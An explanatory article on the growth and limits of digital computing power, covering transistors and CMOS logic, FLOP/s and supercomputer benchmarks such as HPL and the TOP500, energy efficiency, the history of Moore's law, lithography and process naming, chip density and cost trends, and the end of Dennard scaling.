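# Moore's law, exascale computing and the limits on digital computing power

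## Transistors, operations and watts

Digital computing power is the rate at which electronic machines do arithmetic on numbers held as ones and zeros. It has grown exponentially for more than sixty years, at first because manufacturers shrank the transistor, the electronic switch from which nearly every digital circuit is built, and later because designers arranged transistors differently, used more of them and fed them more electricity. The best-known part of that growth is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. A computer's speed depends not only on the number of transistors but also on the energy each calculation takes and the electricity the machine's owner can supply.

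### Switches and chips

A typical transistor has a silicon channel with a terminal at each end, the source and the drain. A third terminal, the gate, is separated from the channel by a layer of insulation, and its voltage determines whether current can pass through the channel. Unlike a mechanical switch, a transistor has no moving parts, doesn't wear out, and switches in a fraction of a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), according to the online textbook *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*. A chip is a small slab of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring between them.

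Almost all digital chips today use CMOS, short for complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor. "Complementary" refers to the pairing of two opposite types of transistor. An n-type transistor conducts when its gate is at the supply voltage, which stands for a 1, and blocks when its gate is at ground, which stands for a 0. A p-type transistor does the reverse. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Transistors and logic gates* begin with the simplest useful circuit, the inverter. It has a p-type transistor between the supply and the output, an n-type transistor between the output and ground, and one input wire that runs to both gates. When the input is 0, the p-type transistor conducts and connects the output to the supply, so the output is 1. When the input is 1, the n-type transistor conducts instead and connects the output to ground, so the output is 0.

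Two transistors of each type make a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. The n-types are in series, so both must conduct to pull the output down, and the p-types are in parallel, so either one can hold it up. NAND gates alone can be combined to compute any logical function, including arithmetic on binary numbers. TU Delft's *Hardware Fundamentals* (2024), another introductory lecture, also builds up from gates to adders and registers, and then to a whole processor. It gives transistor counts of about 7 billion for an Intel server processor of 2016 and 100 billion for Intel's Ponte Vecchio of 2021, which Intel assembled from many smaller chips.

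Ideally, an inverter draws current only when its input changes. While the input holds steady, one of the two transistors blocks the path from the supply to ground. When the input changes, charge moves onto or off the gates, and both transistors briefly conduct in part. The power a CMOS circuit uses is therefore proportional to how often it changes state, according to the University of Oxford notes. Real circuits also draw some current between changes because of leakage, the current that still flows through a transistor in its off state.

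### Operations and bits

People who run scientific simulations count a computer's work in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Floating-point form is a binary version of scientific notation, in which each number has a sign, a run of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. The exponent lets one format hold both the mass of an electron and the mass of a star. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers in this form, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the TOP500 project that ranks the world's supercomputers, defines the operations it counts more narrowly, as additions and multiplications of 64-bit numbers.

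A chip's theoretical peak speed is the number of operations it can complete in one tick of its clock times the number of ticks per second. The TOP500 example is an older Intel processor, the Itanium 2, which completed 4 operations per tick at 1.5 billion ticks per second and so had a peak of 6 billion FLOP/s. A current processor does far more per tick. The LX2, a Chinese chip, has 304 cores, which are processing units that can each run their own instructions. Its clock is only slightly faster, at 1.55 billion ticks per second, but its quoted peak is 60.3 trillion FLOP/s (Cozma, 2026, *TOP500 at ISC’26*), which works out at 128 operations per core per tick.

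Numbers this large are written with prefixes. Each prefix from giga to zetta is a thousand times the one before, according to *SI*, the official list maintained by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). The examples for peta and exa below come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), which summarizes the June 2026 ranking.

| Prefix | Factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| giga | 10^9 | Itanium 2 processor, 6 gigaflop/s at peak |
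| tera | 10^12 | LX2 processor, 60.3 teraflop/s at peak |
| peta | 10^15 | slowest machine in the ranking, 2.66 petaflop/s |
| exa | 10^18 | fastest machine in the ranking, 2.198 exaflop/s |
| zetta | 10^21 | no machine in the ranking; about 455 times the fastest |

An exascale machine can do 10^18 FLOP/s and a zettascale machine could do 10^21, in both cases with 64-bit numbers unless someone states otherwise.

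The more bits (binary digits) a number has, the more work it takes to multiply. A 64-bit number in the format called double precision, or FP64, has 53 significant binary digits, equivalent to about 16 decimal digits. A number in the standard 16-bit format has 11, or about three decimal digits. Long multiplication needs one single-digit product for every pair of digits, which makes 53 × 53 = 2,809 products in double precision and 11 × 11 = 121 in the 16-bit format. In binary, each product takes one small logic gate. Real multipliers use shortcuts, so the true ratio differs, but low-precision arithmetic does need fewer transistors and less energy. Shorter numbers also use less memory and take less energy to move.

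A speed in FLOP/s means little unless the precision of the numbers is also given. Most scientific simulation uses double precision, because rounding errors can build up over millions of successive steps. Most AI work uses 16, 8 or even 4 bits per number, since neural networks can work with less precise numbers. Many chips are now designed primarily for AI. Accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), do many simple operations in parallel and use less energy on each than a general processor (CPU), and newer ones devote much of their silicon to low-precision arithmetic.

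### Measuring a whole machine

Supercomputers are usually tested with High Performance Linpack (HPL), which times how long a machine takes to solve a large "dense" system of linear equations, one in which every unknown appears in every equation. *HPL* (Petitet, Whaley and colleagues, 2018) is free software for running the test. It fills the equations with random numbers and uses 64-bit arithmetic throughout. It solves them by LU factorization, which splits the table of coefficients into two triangular tables, and then finds the unknowns one by one through substitution. This takes about ⅔n³ operations for n equations, so doubling the number of equations means about eight times the work. The machine's HPL speed is the number of operations divided by the time taken. Rankings list this speed as Rmax to distinguish it from the theoretical peak, Rpeak.

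LineShine, the fastest machine in the ranking, is in Shenzhen, China, and runs on LX2 processors. It solved a system of 37,647,359 equations, according to the data file for the June list (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026). By the formula, that takes about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, or four and a half hours at 2.198 exaflop/s. The coefficients alone, at eight bytes each, fill about 11 petabytes of memory.

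The rules of the test ban several methods that would inflate the score. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* rules out Strassen's method, which multiplies tables of numbers in fewer operations than the formula assumes and so would make the calculated rate too high. It also bars programs that solve the equations in low precision and then refine the answer, and programs that imitate floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers. The test is a very regular problem on which machines come fairly close to their peak speed. LineShine reaches 80 percent of its peak, and El Capitan, the American machine in second place, reaches 64 percent. TOP500 warns that no single number, including this score, can reflect a system's overall performance.

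Two companion tests illustrate the warning. HPCG, the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark, has the irregular, data-intensive patterns of many real simulations. LineShine reaches 22 petaflop/s on it, which is one percent of its HPL speed but still the best score of any machine. The other test, HPL-MxP, solves the same kind of equations as HPL but allows the low-precision shortcut if the final answer is as accurate as a 64-bit one. The ranking of the machines changes on this test, and LineShine's lead over CHIE-4, an AI-oriented machine of the Japanese company SoftBank, shrinks. LineShine is about 16 times as fast as CHIE-4 on HPL but only 2.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP, because the shorter numbers speed up CHIE-4 by a factor of 24 and LineShine, which has no accelerators, by a factor of 3.6. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* concludes, reasonably,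 that LineShine is the top machine in double precision but not a leading one for training AI.

The TOP500 lists the 500 fastest machines by HPL speed, and the Green500 ranks the same machines by HPL speed per watt. Both appear every June and November. The TOP500 project began in 1993, and Meuer, Dongarra and Simon, three of its editors, value it as a source of data on technological trends as well as a ranking. The list has gaps because it depends on owners to submit results. China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, according to Tom's Hardware, and at least two large Chinese machines became known only through scientific papers. TOP500 (2026) announced the latest edition on November 16, with the same ten machines at the top as in June.

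To turn such a record into a rate of growth one needs the doubling time, the time that an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. If a quantity grows by some factor over a period t, its doubling time is

T = t × ln 2 / ln(growth factor),

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the six months to June 2026 the combined speed of all 500 machines rose from 14.99 to 18.73 exaflop/s, a factor of 1.25. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.693 / 0.223, or about 1.6 years. Leave LineShine out, however, and the factor falls to 1.10 and the doubling time stretches to about 3.5 years. A doubling time from a short period can hang on one machine, and trends in computing are worth trusting only over many years.

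### Speed, efficiency and power

Power is energy per unit of time, and one watt is one joule per second. Energy efficiency in computing is the number of operations that a machine does with one joule, and this is the same thing as its FLOP/s per watt. It follows that

speed = energy efficiency × power,

or, in units, FLOP per second = FLOP per joule × joules per second. A machine with an efficiency of 50 gigaflops per watt needs 20 megawatts (million watts) to reach one exaflop/s, because 5 × 10^10 times 2 × 10^7 is 10^18. Turned upside down, 50 gigaflops per watt means 20 picojoules, or 20 trillionths of a joule, for each operation. Over a full year at that load the machine would consume about 175 gigawatt-hours.

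A machine's speed is, by definition, its power multiplied by its efficiency. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine draws about 42.2 megawatts at 52.07 gigaflops per watt, which gives its speed of 2.198 exaflop/s. At equal speed, a more efficient machine draws less power. JUPITER Booster in Germany and Aurora in the United States both run HPL at almost exactly one exaflop/s, but in the TOP500 (2026) table for June, JUPITER draws 15.8 megawatts and Aurora 38.7. JUPITER performs 63 gigaflops per watt, compared with Aurora's 26.

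One also has to check whether an efficiency figure is for a chip or a whole machine, because chip makers' figures will nearly always be higher than what an operator measures. Cozma puts the LX2's power at 690 watts, which with its peak of 60.3 teraflop/s gives 87 gigaflops per watt. LineShine as a whole has 52. Part of the gap arises because HPL reaches only 80 percent of the peak. The rest comes from electricity used outside the processors. LineShine has 45,360 LX2s, which at the quoted 690 watts each would draw about 31 of its 42 megawatts.

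For growth over time, the identity has a simple consequence. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates in logarithms add, and so do the reciprocals of their doubling times:

1/T(speed) = 1/T(efficiency) + 1/T(power).

Suppose that efficiency doubles every three years and the electrical power drawn by the largest machines doubles every six. Speed is efficiency times power, so it doubles 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 times a year, or once every two years. Someone who saw only the speeds could not tell how much of the progress came from better hardware and how much from greater power use.

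### When a limit binds

Limits on computing power differ in what it would take to overcome them. Physical limits follow from the laws of nature, and no engineering can remove them for the operations they cover. The standard example is the Landauer limit, the least heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. Other limits apply only to one technology. CMOS transistors, for instance, stop working as good switches if the voltage falls too low, but a switch that works on another principle need not have this problem. Limits can also come from money or electricity supply rather than from the device. An operator whose grid connection delivers 20 megawatts cannot run a 40-megawatt machine until somebody pays for more wires and generation.

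A limit *binds* when it pulls growth below its earlier trend, which can happen long before growth stops. Suppose the operators above, whose machines doubled in speed every two years, can no longer increase their power supply. Efficiency still improves at its old pace, so speed now doubles every three years. After a decade, their largest machine is ten times as fast as at the start, instead of the 32 times that the old trend would have given. The electricity supply has been binding since the first year, even though every new machine was faster than the last.

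## How transistor counts kept doubling, and what it now costs

### The cheapest size for a chip

Moore's law began as an argument about manufacturing cost. Gordon Moore, head of research at the California chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components (transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors) a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each as cheap as possible. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) answered that there is a best number at any given time, and that this number was rising fast.

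Two costs pull in opposite directions. A package costs much the same whether the chip inside has five components or fifty, so adding components spreads that cost. But one defect can ruin a whole chip, and a chip with more components is more likely to have one. The share of chips that work, called the yield, therefore falls as chips get more complex. A simple model, which is not Moore's own, gives the cost per component as

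c(n) = P/n + s × e^(kn),

where n is the number of components, P the cost of the package, s the cost of processing the silicon for one component, and k the average number of fatal defects per component. The yield is e^(−kn), and dividing the silicon cost by it makes the good chips pay for the bad ones. Suppose the package costs a dollar, the silicon costs one cent per component, and k is 0.02. A component then costs 11 cents on a chip of 10, less than 5 cents on a chip of 45, and 55 cents on a chip of 200. With a tenth as many defects, the cheapest chip has about 185 components at 2 cents each. Better manufacturing lowers the minimum and moves it toward larger chips.

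Moore forecast the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, which was not necessarily the largest chip anyone could build. That number was about ten in 1962 and 50 by 1965, he recalled in his *1995 SPIE Speech*. His forecast rested on a line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The number of components on that line doubled about every year. Moore extended it for a decade, to about 1,000 components in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975, and expected the cost per component to fall by 90% in the first five years.

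Ten years later, the doubling had roughly kept to schedule, and complexity had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and a factor of about 32 to finer lines, which together give 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "device and circuit cleverness", mostly ways to use less of the chip's surface for the gaps and wiring between components.

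This cleverness was the largest of the three contributions, but Moore thought it was running out. The densest chip on his graph, a type of memory, needed no electrical contacts inside its array of cells, and he doubted that tighter packing could gain more than another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone had supplied 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore predicted that the pace would slow to roughly one doubling every two years by the end of the decade, which is the version of the law people still use. Cleverness did not run out entirely, and Mollick (2006) counts design software, which helps engineers use the available area better, among its later forms.

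### Printing with light

Finer lines come from photolithography, a way of printing with light. The manufacturer starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimeters across in a modern factory, and coats it with the material that will form the next layer of the chip. The manufacturer then adds a coat of photoresist, a substance that light changes chemically. A machine shines light onto a mask, a plate with the pattern for that layer, and projects a reduced image of it onto the resist. A developer dissolves the exposed parts of the resist. Reactive gas then etches away the material uncovered there, while the remaining resist protects the rest. The manufacturer strips off the resist and starts on the next layer. A processor needs dozens of these cycles, and each pattern has to line up with the ones beneath it to within a few nanometers (billionths of a meter).

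The machine prints one rectangle of the wafer at a time. In most machines the rectangle is at most 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters. This is the reticle limit ("reticle" is another word for the mask), and it caps the size of an ordinary die, the piece of silicon cut from the wafer.

Light spreads as it passes through fine openings, so lines that are too close together blur into one another. The smallest half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, is

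half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / NA.

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for a regular pattern in a single exposure. Shorter wavelengths allow proportionally finer lines, so makers moved from mercury lamps at 436 and 365 nanometers to lasers at 248 and then 193. They also put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised NA to 1.35 and lowered the limit to 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometers. To print finer patterns, they split one layer's pattern over several exposures and set the lines of one between the lines of another. Every extra exposure takes more machine time and another mask.

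The next machines used light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, called extreme ultraviolet or EUV. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. At an NA of 0.33, the formula gives a limit of about 10 nanometers. The newest machines, called High-NA, have an NA of 0.55 and a limit of about 6 nanometers, but they print only half the area at a time.

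### What "2 nm" means

For decades, each generation of manufacturing process made lines about 30 percent narrower, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and let twice as many fit on a chip. Chipmakers named each generation after its half-pitch or gate length, which were about equal until the mid-1990s. Then they began to shorten gates faster than other features. The "130 nm" generation had 70-nanometer gates, the journalist Samuel K. Moore writes in *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020). Later, gates nearly stopped shrinking because shorter ones leaked too much current, but the number in the name kept falling by 30 percent each generation. When Intel introduced its "22 nm" process in 2011, no feature measured 22 nanometers. The gates were 26 nanometers long, the half-pitch was 40, and the upright silicon fins that formed the channels were 8 nanometers wide.

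The gap between a process's name and its actual dimensions is wider still at "2 nm". Neighboring gates are about 48 nanometers apart from center to center, and neighboring wires about 22, according to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*. Two nanometers is the width of only about ten silicon atoms. Gwennap also complains in *Nanometer Nonsense* that both leading contract chipmakers let customers describe chips made with 5 nm technology as 4 nm.

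Paolo Gargini, who led the industry's official roadmap, proposed in 2020 to replace process names such as "5 nm" with three real quantities: the gate pitch, the wire pitch and the number of layers of transistors. "5 nm" would have become G48M36T1. The proposal did not catch on. Process names still put one company's generations in order, but only density figures show how much changed between them.

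### Counts since 1971

Chipmakers publish transistor counts for their processors, so Moore's law is simple to test. The later rows of this table list chips from NVIDIA, the main designer of AI accelerators.

| Year | Processor | Transistors | Doubling time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 2,300 | |
| 1989 | Intel 486 | 1.2 million | 2.0 years |
| 2000 | Intel Pentium 4 | 42 million | 2.1 years |
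| 2010 | NVIDIA Fermi | 3 billion | 1.6 years |
| 2020 | NVIDIA A100 | 54.2 billion | 2.4 years |
| 2026 | NVIDIA Rubin, one die | 168 billion | 3.7 years |
| 2026 | NVIDIA Rubin, both dies | 336 billion | 2.3 years |

Transistor counts grew quickly in the 2000s partly because of the switch from general processors to GPUs, which are much larger. Samuel Moore estimates that counts grew about 15-million-fold between the Intel 4004 and 2020, which works out at one doubling every 2.06 years, very close to the two years in Moore's law.

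The two results for 2026 differ because Rubin combines two dies. NVIDIA gives the count as 336 billion transistors across both dies, which are each as large as the reticle limit permits and are connected by a fast link. The A100 was a single die of 826 square millimeters, already near that limit, so its successors could hardly grow. Almost all of the increase from 54 billion transistors on the A100 to 168 billion on each Rubin die had to come from density, which rose from about 66 million to at least 196 million transistors per square millimeter. The rest of the increase, to 336 billion, came from adding a second die.

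The progress planned for the next few years looks slower than even the 3.7-year pace. Rubin uses a "3 nm" process from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips for other firms. TSMC's next generation, N2, went into production in 2025 and fits roughly 15 percent more transistors into the same area than N3E, the 3 nm version from 2023. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists the gains TSMC promises after N2. Process names that begin with A are in angstroms, or tenths of a nanometer, and "whole chip" means TSMC's standard mixture of 50 percent logic, 30 percent memory and 20 percent analog circuits.

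| Step | Volume production | Logic density | Whole-chip density |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2P to N2U | 2028 | 1.02–1.03 times | |
| N2P to A16 | 2027 | | 1.07–1.10 times |
| N2 to A14 | 2028 | 1.23 times | 1.2 times |
| A14 to A13 | 2029 | 1.06 times | |

Logic density rises by a factor of 1.30 over the four years from N2 through A14 to A13. At that rate, density doubles about once every ten years. The 15 percent increase from N3E to N2 in two years implies the same pace. A13 is a plain shrink of A14 to 97 percent of its length and width, compared with the 70 percent that used to define a generation.

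TSMC has the most to gain from reporting high figures, so its own numbers leave little doubt about the slowdown. The slowdown also extends beyond TSMC. Imec, a Belgian research organization that develops future processes with the main chipmakers, expects gate pitch to fall from 48 nanometers now to 42 around 2030 and then stay there until the mid-2030s. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the expected gate pitch and cell height (the height of a row of logic gates) for each generation. Their product, which measures the area that logic needs, falls from 48 × 132 square nanometers in the 2 nm generation to 39 × 50 in 2038. That is a 3.2-fold gain in density in about 13 years, or a doubling every seven or eight years. The forecast assumes that several technologies still in the laboratory arrive on time.

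### Wires and memory

Most of the gain that imec expects comes from rearranging the circuit rather than shrinking its parts. Designers build logic from standard cells, ready-made blocks such as NAND gates that sit in rows of equal height. A cell's height depends on how many parallel wires, or tracks, must fit across it. A 2 nm cell has six tracks at a pitch of 22 nanometers, so it is 132 nanometers high. By 2038 imec expects a wire pitch of 12 to 16 nanometers. With six tracks at 16 nanometers, the cell would still be 96 nanometers high. Imec's projected height of 50 nanometers also requires cutting the number of tracks to three.

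Chipmakers can save tracks in two main ways. One is to move the wires that supply power to the back of the wafer, which leaves the front for signals. TSMC plans to do this in A16, where it accounts for most of the density gain. The other is the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, which puts the n-type transistor on top of the p-type one instead of beside it. CFETs are difficult to make because the heat needed to form the second layer of transistors can damage the first. The VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) lists working CFET inverters from Intel at a gate pitch of 45 nanometers. Imec considers the design a candidate for production around 2033.

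Wires can't shrink as easily. A pitch of 16 nanometers means a half-pitch of 8, which is too fine for ordinary EUV to print in one exposure, and a pitch of 12 is at the limit of High-NA. Imec therefore thinks the 2038 generation may need machines with an even larger aperture, which nobody sells yet. Shrinking wires also raises their electrical resistance. Halving a copper wire's width and height leaves a quarter of the cross-section, which by itself would quadruple the resistance per unit of length. The actual increase is larger because electrons in very thin wires collide more often with the sides, and the lining that keeps copper from leaking into the insulation can't get much thinner. Higher resistance slows signals, so a chip with tighter wires can end up worse.

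SRAM, the fast memory on a processor, has also lagged behind. It stores each bit in a cell of six transistors, four of which form a pair of inverters that hold each other's output in place. TSMC's densest cell has stayed at about 0.021 square micrometers since its 5 nm process went into production in 2020, according to 快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026), although logic kept getting denser in the 3 nm and 2 nm generations. Designers had packed the cell about as tightly as possible long before, so the rearrangements that save space in logic save less in SRAM. The paired inverters also have to match closely, and tiny random differences matter more as transistors get smaller. A large chip has hundreds of millions of these cells. If even a few in a million lose their bit at the normal voltage, the chip is useless without spare cells or error correction.

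A14 should end the standstill. IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026) reports that TSMC's memory cell will be smaller than 0.017 square micrometers, a cut of at least 19 percent. The whole memory array, including the circuits that read and write the cells, will store 48 megabits per square millimeter, 1.28 times as much as N2P, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026). That would still be one modest improvement in eight years. Memory strongly affects the density of a whole chip. In TSMC's standard mix of logic, memory and analog circuits, a 23 percent gain in logic density would raise chip density by only about 10 percent if the memory and analog circuits did not shrink.

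### More silicon in each package

Transistor density is now growing much more slowly than the number of transistors a customer can buy in one package. Moore foresaw this possibility in 1965, when he wrote that it might be cheaper "to build large systems out of smaller functions", packaged separately and wired together. Yield is the main reason to split a circuit across several dies. A single defect can ruin a large die, but if the maker splits the same circuit across two dies of half the size, it can discard the bad one and pair the good one with another good die. A circuit larger than the reticle limit also won't fit on an ordinary die.

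Rubin has two dies side by side. According to Lockwood, its successor, Rubin Ultra, was to arrive in the second half of 2027 with four reticle-limit dies and 16 stacks of memory. TSMC (2026) makes packages with room for silicon equal in area to 5.5 full exposure rectangles, and plans packages with room for 14 in 2028 and 40 in 2029. The 14-rectangle package will hold about ten large processor dies and 20 stacks of memory. The 40-rectangle package would have room for about 340 square centimeters of silicon, the area of a square more than 18 centimeters on a side.

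Stacking adds more transistors without widening the package. Memory makers already stack many dies and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon. The memory stacks around one Rubin GPU contain 2.5 trillion transistors, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*. Including them brings the package's total to more than eight times the official 336 billion. TSMC plans to offer stacks of two A14 logic dies in 2029. The connections between the dies will be 4.5 micrometers apart, which allows about 49,000 per square millimeter. In 2020, Samuel Moore gave the published record as 12,000 connections per square millimeter.

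Moore's law therefore still appears to hold if we count transistors per package, but not if we measure density. Both measures are correct, but adding a second die costs the customer more than shrinking the transistors did. When transistors shrank by half, twice as many fit on about the same area of silicon, whereas a second die needs as much silicon and processing as the first. Packages can keep growing for years, but the technology no longer ensures the "little extra cost" that is part of the law.

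### What a doubling costs

Chip factories have become some of the most expensive buildings in the world. Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, holds that the cost of a factory doubles every four years. Costs have lately risen more slowly than that. Samsung announced a plant of about $15 billion in 2015, and under Rock's law a comparable one would have cost about $70 billion by 2024. That year, TSMC budgeted about $65 billion for three factories in Arizona, an average of more than $20 billion each. The comparison is loose because plants differ in size, but $20 billion is still far more than most chipmakers can raise.

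Lithography machines account for much of the cost. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines, and its High-NA model costs around $380 million, about twice as much as an ordinary EUV machine. Intel plans to use the High-NA model for its 14A process from 2027 or 2028. TSMC has no plans to use it before 2030. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, told Tom's Hardware that the machine was "very, very expensive" and that the company could still get enough out of the machines it had. The two companies disagree about whether one High-NA exposure is cheaper than two or more ordinary ones.

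About two dozen firms made chips with the most advanced process at the beginning of the century, but by 2020 only Intel, Samsung and TSMC were left. GlobalFoundries, one of the last large competitors, gave up its 7 nm process in 2018. The remaining firms can still struggle to produce working chips. Focus Taiwan reported in May 2026 that Samsung's 2 nm process had a yield of around 55 percent, which means that almost half of its chips went to waste.

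It is hard to establish whether transistors are still getting cheaper. The cost of one is the price of a wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it, so a new process lowers the cost only if density and yield together rise by more than the wafer price. Intel told investors in 2017 that its cost per transistor was still falling at 14 nm and 10 nm. Milind Shah of Google argued in 2023 that the cost had been flat since the 28 nm generation, which dates from about 2012. Khan and Mann (2020), in *AI Chips*, estimated that TSMC charged about $9,300 for a 7 nm wafer and $17,000 for a 5 nm one. The price rose by 82 percent and TSMC's stated gain in logic density was about 80 percent, so a logic transistor cost about the same. Memory shrank less, so its cost per transistor rose.

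The sources disagree partly because Intel reported its own manufacturing costs, while TSMC's customers pay a price that includes profit. The answer also depends on the year, because a new process is most expensive in its first years, when yields are low and the machines are not yet paid off. At the same yield, the average transistor will be cheaper on the coming A14 process than on N2 only if A14 wafers cost less than 20 percent more. IT之家 mentions forecasts that wafer prices will rise by up to 20 percent in 2027 alone. At these rates, savings per transistor as large as Moore expected in 1965 look unattainable.

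Research has become more expensive as well. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) divided the total research spending of chipmakers and their suppliers by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. This number grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept growing at about 35 percent a year. A doubling took 18 times as much research at the end as at the beginning, and research productivity fell by half about every ten years. The estimate is rough, since some of the spending went on designing new products rather than shrinking transistors, and company accounts do not separate the two cleanly. It also treats every doubling as an equal achievement, although the later ones added billions of transistors and the early ones a few thousand. But the industry kept to Moore's schedule for four decades only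 by hiring ever more people, and since 2014 research budgets have kept growing while density has grown more slowly.

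## Why smaller transistors stopped saving power

For about thirty years, shrinking a transistor also reduced the power it used, so a chip could hold twice as many transistors without running hotter. This benefit mattered as much as the extra transistors, but it largely disappeared around 2005, even though transistor counts were still doubling on schedule.

### Dennard scaling

Each time the output of a logic gate rises to the supply voltage and falls back to ground, the circuit turns a little energy into heat. The power it uses for switching is

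P = C × V² × f,

where C is the capacitance of the output (the charge it holds per volt), V the supply voltage, and f the number of times per second that the output rises and falls. The voltage is squared because a higher voltage puts more charge on the output and also gives each unit of charge more energy.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when a manufacturer divides all the dimensions of a transistor, and its voltages, by the same factor k. The electric field inside stays the same, since voltage and distance shrink together, and the transistor works as before. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulator, so it falls by k²/k = k. The transistor also switches k times as fast, because it has k² times less charge to move and only k times less current to move it with. The new power is

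(C/k) × (V/k)² × (k × f) = P/k².

The same area now holds k² times as many transistors, so power per unit of area does not change. This is Dennard scaling.

Now suppose that the manufacturer shrinks everything except the voltage. The new power is (C/k) × V² × (k × f), which is P again. Each transistor uses as much power as before, there are k² times as many of them, and power per unit of area rises by k². Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, derived the same result three decades after the original rule. A typical generation has k = 1.4, which gives these multipliers:

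| Quantity | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Switching speed | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 1 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1.96 |

If voltage falls as transistors shrink, a 100-watt chip still uses 100 watts after one generation and does about 2.7 times as much switching. With fixed voltage, its power rises to 196 watts after one generation and 2,900 watts after five. The manufacturer can limit the increase by keeping the clock speed constant. Power per unit of area then rises by a factor of only 1.4 per generation, but all the extra speed has to come from having more transistors. The falling energy per switch also explains much of Koomey's law, the long-running decline in the energy a calculation takes.

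Chipmakers never followed the rule exactly. From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s they kept the supply at 5 volts so that new chips would work with existing equipment. They could do this because they were also moving to CMOS from an older circuit type that drew current even when idle. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues estimate in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the move cut a processor's power roughly tenfold. After that, voltage fell in step with feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometer, from 5 volts at 0.5 micrometers to about 1.3 volts at 0.13 micrometers, and then nearly stopped falling.

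### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier between source and drain, and the gate voltage lowers that barrier. The gate voltage at which the transistor turns on is its threshold voltage. Heat gives the electrons a spread of energies, so a few always have enough to cross even when the transistor is off, and this is the main source of leakage. The number that can cross falls exponentially with the height of the barrier. If the barrier rises by a voltage v, the current falls by a factor of

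e^(qv / k_B T),

where q is the charge of an electron, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature k_B T/q is about 26 millivolts, so a tenfold change in current takes 26 × ln 10, or about 60 millivolts. The size of the transistor does not appear in the formula. Shrinking it therefore leaves the 60 millivolts as they were, and Horowitz and colleagues note that Dennard had already pointed out the problem in 1974.

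Real transistors do worse, because some of the gate voltage is lost before it reaches the barrier. *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report by a National Research Council committee advising the US government, gives about 1.3 volts as the gate voltage needed to move the barrier by one volt. Chips also run hot, and at 100 °C the two effects together raise the 60 millivolts to about 97. The committee uses a round 100.

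Its formula also gives the leakage of a whole chip. A transistor whose gate is exactly at the threshold passes about one microampere per micrometer of width, and the current drops tenfold for every 100 millivolts below that. For a chip with 100 million transistors, each a micrometer wide, the total leakage is:

| Threshold voltage | Leakage of the chip |
|---|---|
| 800 millivolts | 1 microampere |
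| 400 millivolts | 10 milliamperes |
| 200 millivolts | 1 ampere |
| 100 millivolts | 10 amperes |

Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, so designers could halve them and leakage would still be negligible after rising ten-thousandfold. The next halving still added little waste. But on a 1-volt supply the chip with 200-millivolt thresholds already wastes a watt, and two more generations of Dennard scaling would raise that to about 10 watts, even with the supply reduced to half a volt. Manufacturing variation makes this worse. Dennard and colleagues wrote in 2006 that leakage varied about tenfold between chips from the same process, so the leakiest chips limit how far thresholds can be lowered.

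The supply voltage can't fall far either unless the threshold voltage falls with it. The current through a transistor that is switched on is roughly proportional to the supply voltage minus the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 volts, cutting the supply from 1 volt to 0.5 would leave less than 40 percent of the current, and the chip would slow down.

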